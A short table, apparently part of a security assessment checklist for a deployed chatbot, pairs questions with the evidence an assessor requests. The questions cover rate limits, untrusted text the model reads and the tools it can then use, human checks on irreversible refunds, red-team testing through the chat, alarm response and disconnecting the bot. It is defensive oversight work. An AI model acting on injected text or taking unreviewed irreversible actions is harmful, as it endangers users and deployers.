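| 6. Do limits stop expensive queries and floods of messages? | A slow query that the database cancels, and a message above the limit |
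| 7. Who can write text that the model reads, and what can the model do afterwards? | A list of those fields, with the tools available after the model reads each one |
| 8. Does an employee or a program check actions that nobody can undo? | A recent refund request as the reviewer saw it |
| 9. Has the deployer attacked the current model version through the chat? | The techniques, the attempts at each and the results for each attack |
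| 10. Can the deployer trace a disclosed record to a user and a message? | A full trace for a record the assessor picks |
| 11. Does somebody respond to alarms? | The time between a planned marker alarm and the first response |
| 12. Can employees disconnect the chatbot without closing the website? | A timed drill, and a backup that employees have restored |
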